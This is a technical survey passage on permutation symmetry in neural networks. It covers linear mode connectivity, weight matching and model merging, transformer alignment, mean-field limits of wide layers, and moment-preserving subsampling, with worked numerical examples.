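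Entezari and colleagues measured barriers between networks that they had not reordered. With one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the barrier was 0.017 on MNIST and 0.486 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet18, it was 0.897 on CIFAR-10 and 0.990 on CIFAR-100, close to the error rates of random guessing (0.90 and 0.99). The barrier rose quickly with depth. As width increased, it first rose and then fell, at least in shallow networks.

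Entezari and colleagues could not try all orderings, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. If independently trained networks differ mainly in order, the barriers between them should resemble the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier were similar, both before and after a search for better orderings. The comparison before the search is weak evidence for deep networks, because their barriers were already about as high as they could be. They also proved the conjecture for networks with one wide hidden layer, but only at random initialization, before training.

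Networks that share part of their training give some further support. According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025), networks that start from the same pretrained weights, or share a short first phase of training, are linearly connected without any reordering of their neurons. One would expect this if the early phase determines what each neuron learns.

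### Weight matching

A direct test requires finding a good ordering of the neurons, and a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed three ways to search for one. The best known is weight matching, which keeps network A fixed and reorders B's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to A's. If a and b are the two networks' weight vectors, then |a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b. Reordering changes neither vector's length, so the ordering that minimizes the distance also maximizes the dot product.

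To match two networks, A and B, that each have one hidden layer, we score every pair of units, one from each network, by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights. We then look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is the assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time. Choosing the highest-scoring pair first can miss the highest total. Suppose A's first unit scores 9 with B's first unit and 8 with B's second, while A's second unit scores 8 with B's first and 1 with B's second. Matching the two first units gives a total of 9 + 1 = 10, but the other pairing gives 8 + 8 = 16.

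In a deeper network, the scores in one layer depend on the order of the layers next to it. We can compare the incoming weights of two second-layer units only if we know which first-layer units correspond. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard, and that no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best total (assuming P ≠ NP). They therefore solve one layer at a time:

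1. Start with B in its original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Compute the score of every pair of units in this layer, with B's neighbouring layers in their current order.
4. Solve the assignment problem and reorder B's units accordingly, together with their incoming and outgoing weights.
5. Do the same for the other hidden layers in random order, and repeat the whole round until nothing changes.

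No step can lower the total, and the number of orderings is finite, so the procedure always stops, though possibly at an ordering that isn't the best. It takes a few seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

Activation matching compares units by their outputs instead of their weights. It runs both networks on the same examples, records the output of every unit, and pairs the units whose outputs are most alike. This makes each layer a separate assignment problem. The third method searches for the ordering that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. It worked best in the experiments, but only by a fairly small margin, and it took much more computation.

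### What reordering achieved

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for ResNet-20, a small image network with residual connections, only when Ainsworth and colleagues made the network 32 times as wide as usual. This was the first line without a barrier between two independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reordering the neurons lowered the barrier by 67%.

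Whether reordering neurons connects two networks also depends on training. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find reorderings that connect networks early in training. They also constructed weights that no reordering connects, but these are unlike the weights SGD finds. This counterexample does not refute the conjecture, which is about the solutions SGD prefers. A failed search does not refute it either, because there are too many orderings to try them all. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

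Some of the remaining barrier arises because matched units are only partly correlated, so averaging them weakens their signals. If two signals with equal variance have a correlation of 0.5, their average has 75% of the variance of either one, and this loss accumulates from layer to layer. Jordan and colleagues (2023) lowered the barrier further by rescaling the inputs to the activation functions in the interpolated network.

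The theory now extends beyond random initialization, but only for shallow networks. In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), Ferbach and colleagues proved that wide networks with one hidden layer trained by SGD are, with high probability, linearly connected after their neurons are reordered. Optimal transport is the study of how to match one distribution with another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. If the units of both networks are like independent samples from the same distribution, then in a wide enough layer almost every unit has a similar unit to match with in the other network.

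How wide the networks must be depends on m, the number of coordinates per unit. For general random samples with m above 2, the typical distance between matched units shrinks like n^(−1/m) as the number of units n grows, so with m = 10, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many units. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from a teacher, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again as width grows, a pattern called double descent.

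Nearly all of this evidence is about pairs of networks. The conjecture is stronger, because under it each network has one ordering that works with every other network. Even if we reorder B and C to fit A, there can still be a barrier between B and C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out this gap and shows that a single reordering can align two networks throughout their training, and also as pruning removes more and more of their weights. For three separate networks, it reports only that the barriers fall as width grows.

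### What weight matching aligns

Weight matching looks for the smallest distance between two networks, but the matched networks are still far apart. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024) found that matching reduced the distance by only 6.6% for VGG-11 (a convolutional network without residual connections), 7.0% for ResNet-20 and 20.3% for a fully connected network on MNIST. They also estimated the barrier between the matched networks from the slope and curvature of the loss at each network, which should work if the networks are close. For VGG-11, the estimate was 2.96, far above the true barrier of 0.035.

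Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the weight matrix's singular value decomposition takes the component of the layer's input along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value s, and outputs the result along the direction u. Reordering units changes the directions but never the singular values. In ten networks trained from different seeds, the singular values of the hidden layers were almost the same before any reordering, so only the directions needed to be aligned. Weight matching mainly aligned the directions that had the largest singular values, which affect the layer's output most.

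This can leave the distance almost unchanged. Suppose, for example, that two matrices each have one part with s = 10 and 900 parts with s = 1, and that all the parts point in unrelated directions. The squared distance is 2 × (100 + 900) = 2,000. Aligning the large part perfectly reduces it to 1,800, so the distance falls by only about 5%.

Activation matching aligned the same leading directions. Minimizing the loss of the averaged network also produced low barriers between pairs of networks, but it did not align those directions, and it did worse than weight matching when Ito and colleagues merged three or more networks. A low barrier between two networks therefore doesn't prove that their units correspond.

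### Wide networks that connect without reordering

A later result raises a more serious doubt by challenging the natural assumption that reordering works better in wide networks because they have more orderings to choose from. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) averaged wide networks without reordering their neurons. Accuracy rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the originals. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals without reordering, and 5.1 points less accurate after weight matching. For VGG-11 at 16 times its usual width, the gap was 1.3 points without reordering and 7.0 after weight matching.

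These averages come from three merges that varied widely (2.7 ± 1.5 against 5.1 ± 2.9 for ResNet-20), so they don't establish that reordering does harm. Reordering still helped slightly on MNIST. Accuracy also stayed high when random reorderings were applied before averaging, which is hard to explain if the units have to match.

The result depends on one adjustment. The averaged networks chose the right classes with too little confidence, so Ito and colleagues divided all of each network's scores by the same number, the temperature, before softmax turned them into probabilities. This changes the network's confidence but not which class scores highest. They fitted the temperature on a fifth of the test images and measured the loss on the rest. With the adjustment, the barrier fell to nearly zero as width grew, but without it, it did not. Ainsworth and colleagues had reached a zero barrier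 at the same width without the adjustment, so their reordering achieved something that plain averaging does not.

The lost confidence is a clue to the mechanism. Let a_A and a_B be the outputs of a hidden layer in the two networks, and W_A and W_B the weights that follow. If the averaged network has ½(a_A + a_B) at this layer, the next layer receives

½(W_A + W_B) · ½(a_A + a_B) = ¼(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + W_A a_B + W_B a_A).

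The last two terms are interference, because each applies one network's weights to the other's signals. If they are close to zero, the averaged network carries out both computations side by side in the same units, and its final scores are proportional to the sum of the two networks' scores. Averaging scores in this way, known as ensembling, is a standard method for improving predictions, so it is not surprising that accuracy stays high.

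Each layer halves the signals again. With four layers, the scores are an eighth of the ensemble's. A lead of 8 between two classes, or 99.97% confidence, shrinks to a lead of 1, or 73% confidence. A suitable temperature corrects this.

Ito and colleagues attribute the missing interference to low-rank weight matrices. Such a matrix responds to only a few directions in its input space, and the other network's signals mostly lie in other directions. For a given rank, the overlap shrinks as the layer gets wider. If a matrix responds to 20 directions and a signal points in a random direction, the matrix picks up on average 20/64, or 31%, of the signal's squared length in a layer of 64 units, but only 1% in a layer of 2,048. Weight decay keeps the rank low. When they weakened the weight decay, the rank rose and the averaged networks no longer worked.

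The argument also depends on the ReLU of an average being roughly the average of the ReLUs. This fails when a unit's two inputs have opposite signs. For example, if the inputs are 3 and −1, the ReLU of their average is 1, but the average of their ReLUs is 1.5. Experiments suggest that the approximation holds well enough in practice.

Two networks can therefore connect because their units do similar things or because their computations do not interfere with each other. Only the first reason supports the idea that the networks are the same apart from the order of their neurons.

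### Reordering to keep two networks apart

If interference is the obstacle, one can choose an ordering that reduces it instead of one that makes the networks similar. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, take this approach. For each hidden layer, they look for the permutation P that minimizes the size of the two interference terms, either measured on unlabelled examples or estimated from the weights alone as

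|W′_A P W_B|² + |W′_B Pᵀ W_A|²,

where W and W′ are the weight matrices before and after the layer. P appears twice in each term, which makes the problem harder than ordinary assignment, so they solve it approximately. In return, each layer can be treated separately.

The table gives the test accuracy of the averaged networks in percent:

| Method | Fully connected, 512 units per layer, MNIST | VGG-11, usual width, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, 16 times usual width, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, 32 times usual width, CIFAR-100 |
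|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 97.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 74.5 |
| Averaging without reordering | 93.4 | 60.9 | 82.8 | 61.4 |
| Weight matching | 97.6 | 80.4 | 85.3 | 61.4 |
| Least interference, from weights | 96.7 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 70.2 |
| Least interference, from examples | 97.1 | 87.0 | 92.0 | 73.2 |

Two VGG-11 networks can now be merged without loss at their usual width. Weight matching still works best on MNIST, where the two networks may have learned mostly the same features.

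Ito and colleagues then merged two clearly different networks, one ResNet-20 trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and another trained on the other five. They reordered the neurons of one network and added the weights instead of averaging, which would have halved them. Each network has five outputs, so every output in the merged network stands for one class from each group. The merged network classified 83.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two originals. Weight matching did worse here than averaging without any reordering.

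They also merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. The merged network's scores were nearly proportional to those of the ensemble. Networks trained on different tasks cannot be reordered copies of each other, so successful merging is poor evidence that two networks are the same apart from the order of their neurons.

### Transformers

For transformers, reordering by itself achieves very little. Li and Shen tested pairs of published models, including two versions of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. One was trained on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection without duplicates. They measured the barrier on text from Wikipedia:

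| Alignment of the two Pythia-160M models | Loss barrier |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Weight matching | 6.04 |
| Also learning continuous symmetries of one model | 0.27 |
| Also learning continuous symmetries of both models | 0.18 |

A barrier of 6.28 is very large in terms of perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The two original networks had perplexities of 71 and 64, while their average had a perplexity of about 36,000. After the full alignment, perplexity was at most 82 anywhere on the line between them.

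Continuous symmetries matter because networks that compute the same function can differ in the scale of their weights as well as the order of their neurons. Suppose the output is v·w·x with v·w = 1. One network has weights (v, w) = (1, 1) and another has (100, 0.01). Their average is (50.5, 0.505), whose product is 25.5 instead of 1, and the error grows without limit as the imbalance increases. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues prove that barriers between equivalent settings can be unbounded in this way. Transformers also have continuous symmetries that involve rotations of the residual stream and invertible matrices inside the attention heads.

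Li and Shen begin with weight matching, which here includes a first estimate of the rotation and the matrices. They then keep the order of heads and hidden units fixed and adjust the continuous transformations by gradient descent, with each step lowering the loss at a random point on the line between the models. When they also allow the order to change, no unit moves. Transforming both models makes the search easier than transforming only one, although they prove that it adds no new possibilities.

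The method also works for larger models, though not equally well. For Pythia-6.9B, the barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18. For two versions of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it fell from 8.10 to 1.53. Perplexity at the OLMo midpoint was still 52, compared with about 11 for the original models. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization affect the results, as well as size.

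A low barrier on one kind of text is also weak evidence about other abilities. The transformations were learned on Wikipedia text, and a tenth of the way along the line between the two Pythia-160M models, perplexity was 45, better than either original. This suggests that the procedure partly adapts the models in between to that kind of text. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Pythia-410M answered 81.5% correctly, compared with 60.0% for the aligned average of the two versions and 31.5% for the plain average. On a second set of science questions, the original scored 51.9% and the aligned average 35.7%.

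Tran and colleagues matched transformers on a range of tasks and found that whether they connect depends strongly on the positional encoding.

The training method matters too. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with Muon, a newer method that evens out the singular values of each update. AdamW produced weight matrices with a few outlying singular values, while Muon's were more concentrated. Since reordering neurons cannot change singular values, an AdamW network and a Muon network cannot be reordered copies of each other. Curved paths of low loss still connected the two networks, but the loss rose substantially along the straight line between them. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a problem for a small ReLU network in which every path between the two methods' solutions involves a rise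 in loss.

### Networks whose neurons cannot trade places

If random neuron order causes the barrier, networks without permutation symmetry should connect without alignment. Lim and colleagues' networks with frozen weights can connect this way, and so can networks trained with syre, which pulls each weight towards its own random value. In both cases, the fixed random values have to be large. Other designs also remove the symmetry in theory, but separately trained copies of them still do not connect.

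*Beyond Structural Symmetries* explains the difference in terms of whether neurons are identifiable, meaning that the same neuron takes on the same role in every training run. It treats each weight as the sum of a fixed part and a trained part, and measures the smallest trained part that lets a given unit compute a given function. Suppose two units have fixed weights 10 and −10, and the task needs one unit with weight 11 and one with weight −9. If the first unit gets 11 and the second gets −9, each trained part is 1, and the sum of their squares is 2. If the roles are swapped, the trained parts are −19 and 21, and the sum is 802. Training favours small trained parts, so every run should arrive at the first assignment. If both fixed parts were zero, the two sums would be equal.

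The fixed parts must differ in ways that affect how the units respond to the data. If the inputs to a layer of n units vary in only k independent directions, only the fixed weights along those directions matter. The paper proves that, for random fixed weights, the smallest gap between two units is at least of the order of √k · n^(−2/k). With 1,000 units, the factor n^(−2/k) is one millionth for k = 1 but 0.87 for k = 100. When k = 1, the units are so close together that many can be swapped with almost no effect, while at k = 100 they stay well apart. This probably explains why Lim and colleagues had no success when they fixed only the biases, since each unit has just one.

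The paper also proves that when the trained part of each unit is small compared with the fixed part, the layer's output changes almost linearly along the straight line between the two networks. This happens because each ReLU unit switches on for nearly the same inputs in both networks and everywhere between them.

This makes the networks weaker evidence for the conjecture than they first appear. They connect without alignment partly because they share most of their weights from the start. The sharing also limits what they can learn, because a network whose trained part is small stays close to one with random, untrained features. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves that such a network cannot approximate some functions well.

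## What happens when a layer becomes very wide?

Since the order of hidden units doesn't matter, a histogram of their weights describes a layer completely. As the layer becomes wider, this histogram can approach a fixed probability distribution. The mean-field limit uses that distribution, instead of a list of units, to describe an infinitely wide layer. The name comes from physics, where mean-field theories replace the forces between individual particles with an average force.

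### From a list of units to a distribution

The mean-field limit starts from a layer that averages its units' contributions instead of adding them:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x).

An average over units is also an integral over the distribution ρ of their weights:

f_ρ(x) = ∫ v σ(w·x) dρ(v, w).

For a layer of n units, ρ assigns probability 1/n to each unit's weights. The formula also works for smooth distributions, so it covers both finite and infinitely wide layers.

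The loss is convex in ρ, although it is generally not convex in the weights. A function is convex if there is no barrier on the straight line between any two points. Because the integral is linear in ρ, a mixture of two distributions gives the same mixture of their outputs:

f_{(1−λ)ρ_A + λρ_B} = (1 − λ) f_{ρ_A} + λ f_{ρ_B}.

If the error on each example is a convex function of the output, as squared error is, then

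L((1 − λ)ρ_A + λρ_B) ≤ (1 − λ)L(ρ_A) + λL(ρ_B).

Averaging the weights of the two networks for |x| in the previous section lost the function they computed. But the two networks have the same distribution, so mixing their distributions changes nothing. Mixing two different 500-unit networks in equal parts gives a 1,000-unit network whose output is the average of the original outputs.

Convexity in ρ does not guarantee that training succeeds, because it concerns straight lines between distributions, which gradient descent generally cannot follow. Along such a line, probability disappears in one place and appears in another, whereas gradient descent can only move units continuously through weight space.

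### How the distribution changes during training

For the loss ½(f(x) − y)² averaged over the data, define

Ψ(v, w; ρ) = −E[(y − f_ρ(x)) v σ(w·x)],

where E is the average over the data. If θᵢ = (vᵢ, wᵢ) denotes the weights of unit i, gradient flow moves it according to

dθᵢ/dt = −∇Ψ(θᵢ; ρ_t),

with time scaled to cancel the factor 1/n in the gradient. The difference y − f_ρ(x) is the layer's current error. Each unit therefore moves so that its contribution matches that error better. The other units influence it only through f_ρ, and thus only through the distribution. In a layer of 1,000 units, changing one unit's contribution by 1 changes the output, and hence the error that every other unit responds to, by just 0.001.

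The distribution itself follows the equation

∂ρ_t/∂t = ∇·(ρ_t ∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t)).

The equation is a conservation law, like the one for a flowing liquid, and it does not contain n. The density in a region of weight space falls when more units leave the region than enter it.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved that this equation describes SGD in the limit of large n. The units start at independent random weights, and the step size is proportional to 1/n, so reaching a fixed time T takes about nT steps. Up to any such T, the histogram of the units' weights converges to the solution of the equation. This is a law of large numbers, since the limit is deterministic even though the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. The theorem requires a bounded, smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and it gives no rate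 of convergence.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos trained networks with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden units on MNIST. The three largest networks had nearly identical histograms of outgoing weights.

They also proved a property called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means statistical independence. The units start out independent, but training makes them dependent because all their updates use the same error. As n grows, this dependence vanishes among any fixed number of units, which behave in the limit like independent draws from ρ_t.

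### How wide is wide enough?

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, bounded the difference between the loss of a finite network and the loss in the mean-field limit. If the outgoing weights are fixed, then up to time T the difference is, with high probability, at most of order

e^(KT) [√(log n / n) + √(ε(m + log n))].

Here ε is the step size, and K depends on the activation function, the data and the initial weights. The first term does not contain m, so, unlike in an earlier bound, the required width does not grow with the number of coordinates per unit. However, the step size must be small compared with 1/m.

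The bound loosens quickly as training time increases. If K = 1, extending training from T = 2 to T = 5 multiplies it by e³, or about 20. Offsetting this increase in the first term takes about 400 times as many units. If the outgoing weights are trained too, e^(KT³) replaces e^(KT), and the same extension multiplies the bound by more than 10⁵⁰. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real network may stay much closer to the limit.

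### When does training reach the global minimum?

A distribution stops changing when the gradient of Ψ is zero at the weights of every unit it contains. This does not guarantee a global minimum, because adding a unit with other weights might still lower the loss. For example, a layer of identical units can get stuck this way.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that such points do not stop training in the infinite-width limit if two main conditions hold:

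- The units' contributions must scale in a regular way with their weights. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU unit, for example, multiplies its contribution by four. For a sigmoid unit, it is enough that doubling the outgoing weight doubles the contribution.
- The initial distribution must be spread widely enough through weight space. A distribution that reaches every region satisfies this condition.

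If the distribution of units is not yet optimal, adding some kind of unit would lower the loss. The spread of the distribution ensures that similar units already exist, and the scaling property lets their contributions grow. Gradient flow preserves the necessary spread at every finite time, so the distribution can escape the neighbourhood of a bad stationary point.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, if the distribution converges as training continues, its limit is a global minimum. The loss of finite networks then approaches the global minimum as both width and training time go to infinity. The theorem does not prove that the distribution converges or give the number of units or the training time needed for a given accuracy. It also assumes exact gradients and continuous time. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, moderately sized networks behaved as the theorem predicts, even in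 high dimension.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, also gave conditions for global convergence. They found that for large n the speed of descent does not depend on n and the remaining approximation error falls as 1/n. Their experiments on a physical energy function with up to 25 dimensions agreed with this prediction.

### Following the limit for longer

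Some problems require training times far longer than Mei and colleagues' bound covers. One example is a single-index model, in which the target depends on the input only through one unknown direction. If the signal pointing to this direction is weak at the start, the units take a long time to align with it.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, studied such models in which each unit has m incoming weights and no trainable outgoing weight. The information exponent k measures how weak the initial signal is. For k of at least 4, training takes time of order m^(k/2), which is of order 10,000 when m = 100 and k = 4. Earlier bounds for networks of practical size reached only times of order log m, which is about 5 for the same m. Glasgow and colleagues proved that a number of units polynomial in m is enough for the network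 to follow the mean-field limit throughout training.

Their general theorem requires the landscape to be convex near the solution's units, and a disturbance to one unit to have, on average, little effect on the others. It also requires each unit's weights to stay on a sphere. They do not believe all their conditions are necessary.

A year later, Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, obtained a bound that holds at all times. Let Δ be the differences between the weights of the finite network's units and those of units that start at the same place and follow the mean-field limit. To a first approximation,

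dΔ/dt = DΔ − HΔ + e.

The term e is the random error, of order 1/√n, from having only n units. H damps the differences, while D can amplify them. The earlier exponential bounds allow amplification at a constant rate forever. Glasgow and Bruna use the fact that D is at most proportional to the square root of the mean-field loss, so amplification fades as the network learns. If the loss falls faster than 1/t², the total amplification stays finite.

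If the loss falls like t^(−c) with c > 2, the squared difference between the outputs of the finite network and the limit is at most of order n^(−min(1, c/6)), ignoring logarithmic and dimension-dependent factors. This bound is 1/n for c = 6 and 1/√n for c = 3.

The weights may still drift far from the limit. Suppose a difference X from the limit follows dX/dt = −λX + e, with λ = 0.0001 and e = 0.0001. X starts at 0 and approaches e/λ = 1, but if its effect on the output is √λ·X, the effect never exceeds 0.01. The weights drift mainly in weakly damped directions, which hardly affect the output.

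Glasgow and Bruna follow the differences until a time of order n^(1/6). By then, both losses are small. Under gradient flow, the finite network's loss cannot rise again, so its output must stay close to the limit's. The result needs no added noise and extends to finite training sets and finite step sizes. However, it assumes that the mean-field loss falls fast enough, which it often did in their synthetic experiments when the target was smooth.

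In *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026) instead use strong weight decay. They study SGD that sees each example only once, and prove that the output on any fixed input stays within order 1/√n of the limit at all times. The weight decay must be strong enough that two networks trained on the same examples get closer together at every step, wherever they start.

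This is a severe restriction. If the second network is a copy of the first with two units swapped, those units must approach each other as the networks do. In the long run all units become nearly identical, so the wide layer can compute little more than a single unit can. Glasgow and Bruna's result is therefore more informative about layers whose units learn different things.

### Why the factor 1/n matters

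Many theories of wide networks use the factor 1/√n instead of 1/n. If each unit's contribution changes by δ in the direction that reduces the error, the output changes by δ with the factor 1/n, but by √n·δ with the factor 1/√n. With many units, tiny movements are then enough to fit the data. The table compares the two choices for 10,000 units whose initial contributions have typical size 1 and random signs:

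| | Factor 1/n | Factor 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output before training | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change per unit needed to move the output by 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| What the units respond to | can change greatly | stays almost the same |
| Limit of infinite width | a moving distribution | a fixed kernel |

A kernel measures the similarity between inputs. When the kernel is fixed, training amounts to a classical method that predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Huang and Deng call this the lazy regime and contrast it with feature learning, in which the units come to respond to different properties of the input.

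Mei and colleagues related the two regimes by multiplying the mean-field network's output by a factor α and rescaling time to match. With one set of outgoing weights fixed throughout, the network differs from the fixed-kernel description by at most order m^(3/2)t²/α. The kernel therefore describes the beginning of training, and does so for longer when α is larger. Permutation symmetry holds in both regimes, so it cannot by itself determine whether a network learns features.

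### Several hidden layers

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has a fixed number of coordinates, m. In a second hidden layer, each unit has one incoming weight for every unit in the first, so m grows with the width of the first layer. A single distribution over a fixed space no longer describes the network, because each weight between the hidden layers connects two hidden units, and permuting the units of either layer moves it.

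Nguyen and Pham (2021), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, solve this by giving each unit a random label that never changes. The weight between two units is then a function of their two labels and time. Drawing more labels gives a wider network, while the functions stay the same. In the limit, training becomes a system of differential equations for these functions. They prove that a network's training follows this system closely if its narrowest hidden layer is wide enough.

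Independent random starting weights cause a new problem when there are at least three hidden layers and every layer averages its inputs. Averaging over so many weights removes the differences between the signals that units in the middle layers receive. For common architectures with constant initial biases, training then changes all weights between two middle layers by the same amount, so it adjusts only one number however many weights there are. For example, weights of 0.3, −1.2 and 0.8 might become 0.5, −1.0 and 1.0.

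Nguyen and Pham avoid this by using starting weights that are correlated in a special way. They prove that networks of any depth that start this way converge to the global minimum under further assumptions, including one about how training converges. The result does not cover the usual independent initialization of deep networks. For networks with one or two hidden layers, they also prove global convergence from independent starting weights, under similar assumptions.

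### Units that specialize but remain exchangeable

Training often gives units different roles. Huang and Deng illustrate this with a target that depends on two directions. In the mean-field regime, the units move far from their starting weights and line up with one direction or the other. This specialization may seem to contradict the claim that the units are interchangeable.

Units can have different roles within a single training run even though their joint probability distribution over many runs is symmetric. Random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Starting weights drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable, and they remain so because training is equivariant. Suppose a layer has two units and the task needs one unit of type A and one of type B. Half of all runs end with (A, B) and the other half with (B, A), so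 both positions are equally likely to hold type A.

The two units are exchangeable but not independent, since if one is of type A, the other must be of type B. In a wide layer this dependence becomes weak. If exactly half of 1,000 units are of type A in every run, each unit has a 50% chance of being one of them. Once we know that one unit is of type A, the chance for another is 499/999, or about 49.95%. Specialization appears in the mean-field limit as a distribution with two peaks, while any two units are almost independent.

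The weak dependence can still matter for the layer as a whole. Among 1,000 independent units, the number of type A would typically differ from 500 by about 16, but here it is always exactly 500. Propagation of chaos concerns a fixed number of units and does not imply that all n trained units together behave like an independent sample.

Huang and Deng compare specialization to symmetry breaking in physics, where a symmetric system settles into a state without that symmetry. They note that specialization begins abruptly only in some models.

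### Keeping a random sample of the units

If a distribution describes a layer, a random sample of its units should approximate the layer's function. Suppose we draw n′ units independently from a trained layer and average their contributions. For a given input, let s be the standard deviation of the contributions vᵢσ(wᵢ·x) across the original units. The sample average has the right expected value, and its expected squared error is

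s²/n′.

The typical error is therefore s/√n′. For s = 2, keeping 100 units gives an error of about 0.2, and keeping 10,000 gives about 0.02. Halving the error takes four times as many units. Drawing without repeats from n units multiplies the squared error by (n − n′)/(n − 1), which is close to 1 when n′ is much smaller than n. In an ordinary layer that adds its units, we must also multiply the outgoing weights of the kept units by n/n′.

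This calculation holds for any trained layer with one output, even one that is not close to its mean-field limit. The rate does not depend on m. Approximating the whole distribution of weights is much harder. For m above 2, Guillin and colleagues' bound on the distance between the sample and the distribution shrinks only like n′^(−1/m), the same rate as for matching the units of two networks. So a sample can reproduce the layer's output well even when many of the original units have no close counterpart in it.

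A classical theorem by Andrew Barron, which Mei and colleagues cite, guarantees that if a target function is sufficiently regular, some network with n′ units approximates it with a squared error of order 1/n′. Random sampling achieves the same order without examining the units, so it is the baseline for any method of choosing or reweighting them.

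## How few objects can stand in for many?

A random sample of n′ hidden units reproduces a layer's output with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√n′. Choosing the objects carefully, and letting each one count for several, can make the error much smaller. Wang and colleagues prove that for suitably smooth functions, about (log n)^m objects can replace n objects with m coordinates each, with an error that goes to zero as n grows. The same objects work for all such functions, so they can be chosen without knowing the function.

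The replacement is a weighted set, in which each object wᵢ has a nonnegative weight cᵢ for the number of originals it represents. A function with the sum decomposition ρ(Σ φ(wᵢ)) takes the value ρ(Σ cᵢφ(wᵢ)) on the weighted set. Every weight starts at 1. The method changes only the weights, not the objects, until most weights are zero, and then drops the objects with zero weight.

### Why moments are enough

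The proof starts with polynomials. Suppose each object has two coordinates, x and y, and we want the sum of xᵢyⱼ over all pairs of different objects. It equals

(Σ xᵢ)(Σ yᵢ) − Σ xᵢyᵢ,

because the first product contains every pair and the last sum removes the pairs of an object with itself. For the points (1, 3) and (2, 4), this gives 3·7 − 11 = 10, which matches 1·4 + 2·3. Products over three or more different objects work the same way. One multiplies out and subtracts the terms in which two of the objects coincide, which leaves sums over fewer different objects.

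Repeating this step lets us write every permutation-invariant polynomial of degree k in terms of sums over the objects, where each summand is a product of at most k coordinates of one object. Dividing these sums by n gives the moments of orders 1 to k. So any change to the objects or their weights that preserves the total weight and these moments leaves every such polynomial unchanged.

The number of sums to preserve, including the total weight, is N = C(m + k, k), which does not depend on n. For m = 2 and k = 2, the six sums are the total weight and the sums of x, y, x², xy and y².

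### Removing one object at a time

Vladimir Tchakaloff proved in 1957 that N weighted objects are always enough to match all N sums. *Caratheodory-Tchakaloff Subsampling* (Piazzon, Sommariva and Vianello, 2016) derives the version for finite sets from Carathéodory's theorem in convex geometry. The proof also gives a procedure for finding the objects and their weights. *Efficient and Robust Carathéodory-Steinitz Pruning of Positive Discrete Measures* (Bělík, Chan and Narayan, 2025) attributes this procedure to Ernst Steinitz.

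If there are more than N objects, the weights outnumber the sums to preserve. Linear algebra then guarantees a null vector, which is a list of numbers, not all zero, any multiple of which can be added to the weights without changing the sums.

Take the points 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with weight 1, and let k = 2. Here N = C(3, 2) = 3, so one point can go. The null vector is (1, −3, 3, −1):

- Its entries add up to 1 − 3 + 3 − 1 = 0, so the total weight stays the same.
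- Multiplied by the points, they add up to 0 − 3 + 6 − 3 = 0, so the sum stays the same.
- Multiplied by the squares, they add up to 0 − 3 + 12 − 9 = 0, so the sum of squares stays the same.

Subtracting t times this vector changes the weights to 1 − t, 1 + 3t, 1 − 3t and 1 + t. As t grows from zero, the third weight reaches zero first, at t = 1/3. The point 2 disappears, and the other three points have weights 2/3, 2 and 4/3.

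| | Points 0, 1, 2, 3 with weight 1 each | Points 0, 1, 3 with weights 2/3, 2, 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 14 |
| Sum of cubes | 36 | 38 |
| Σ exp(0.1w) | 4.6764 | 4.6768 |
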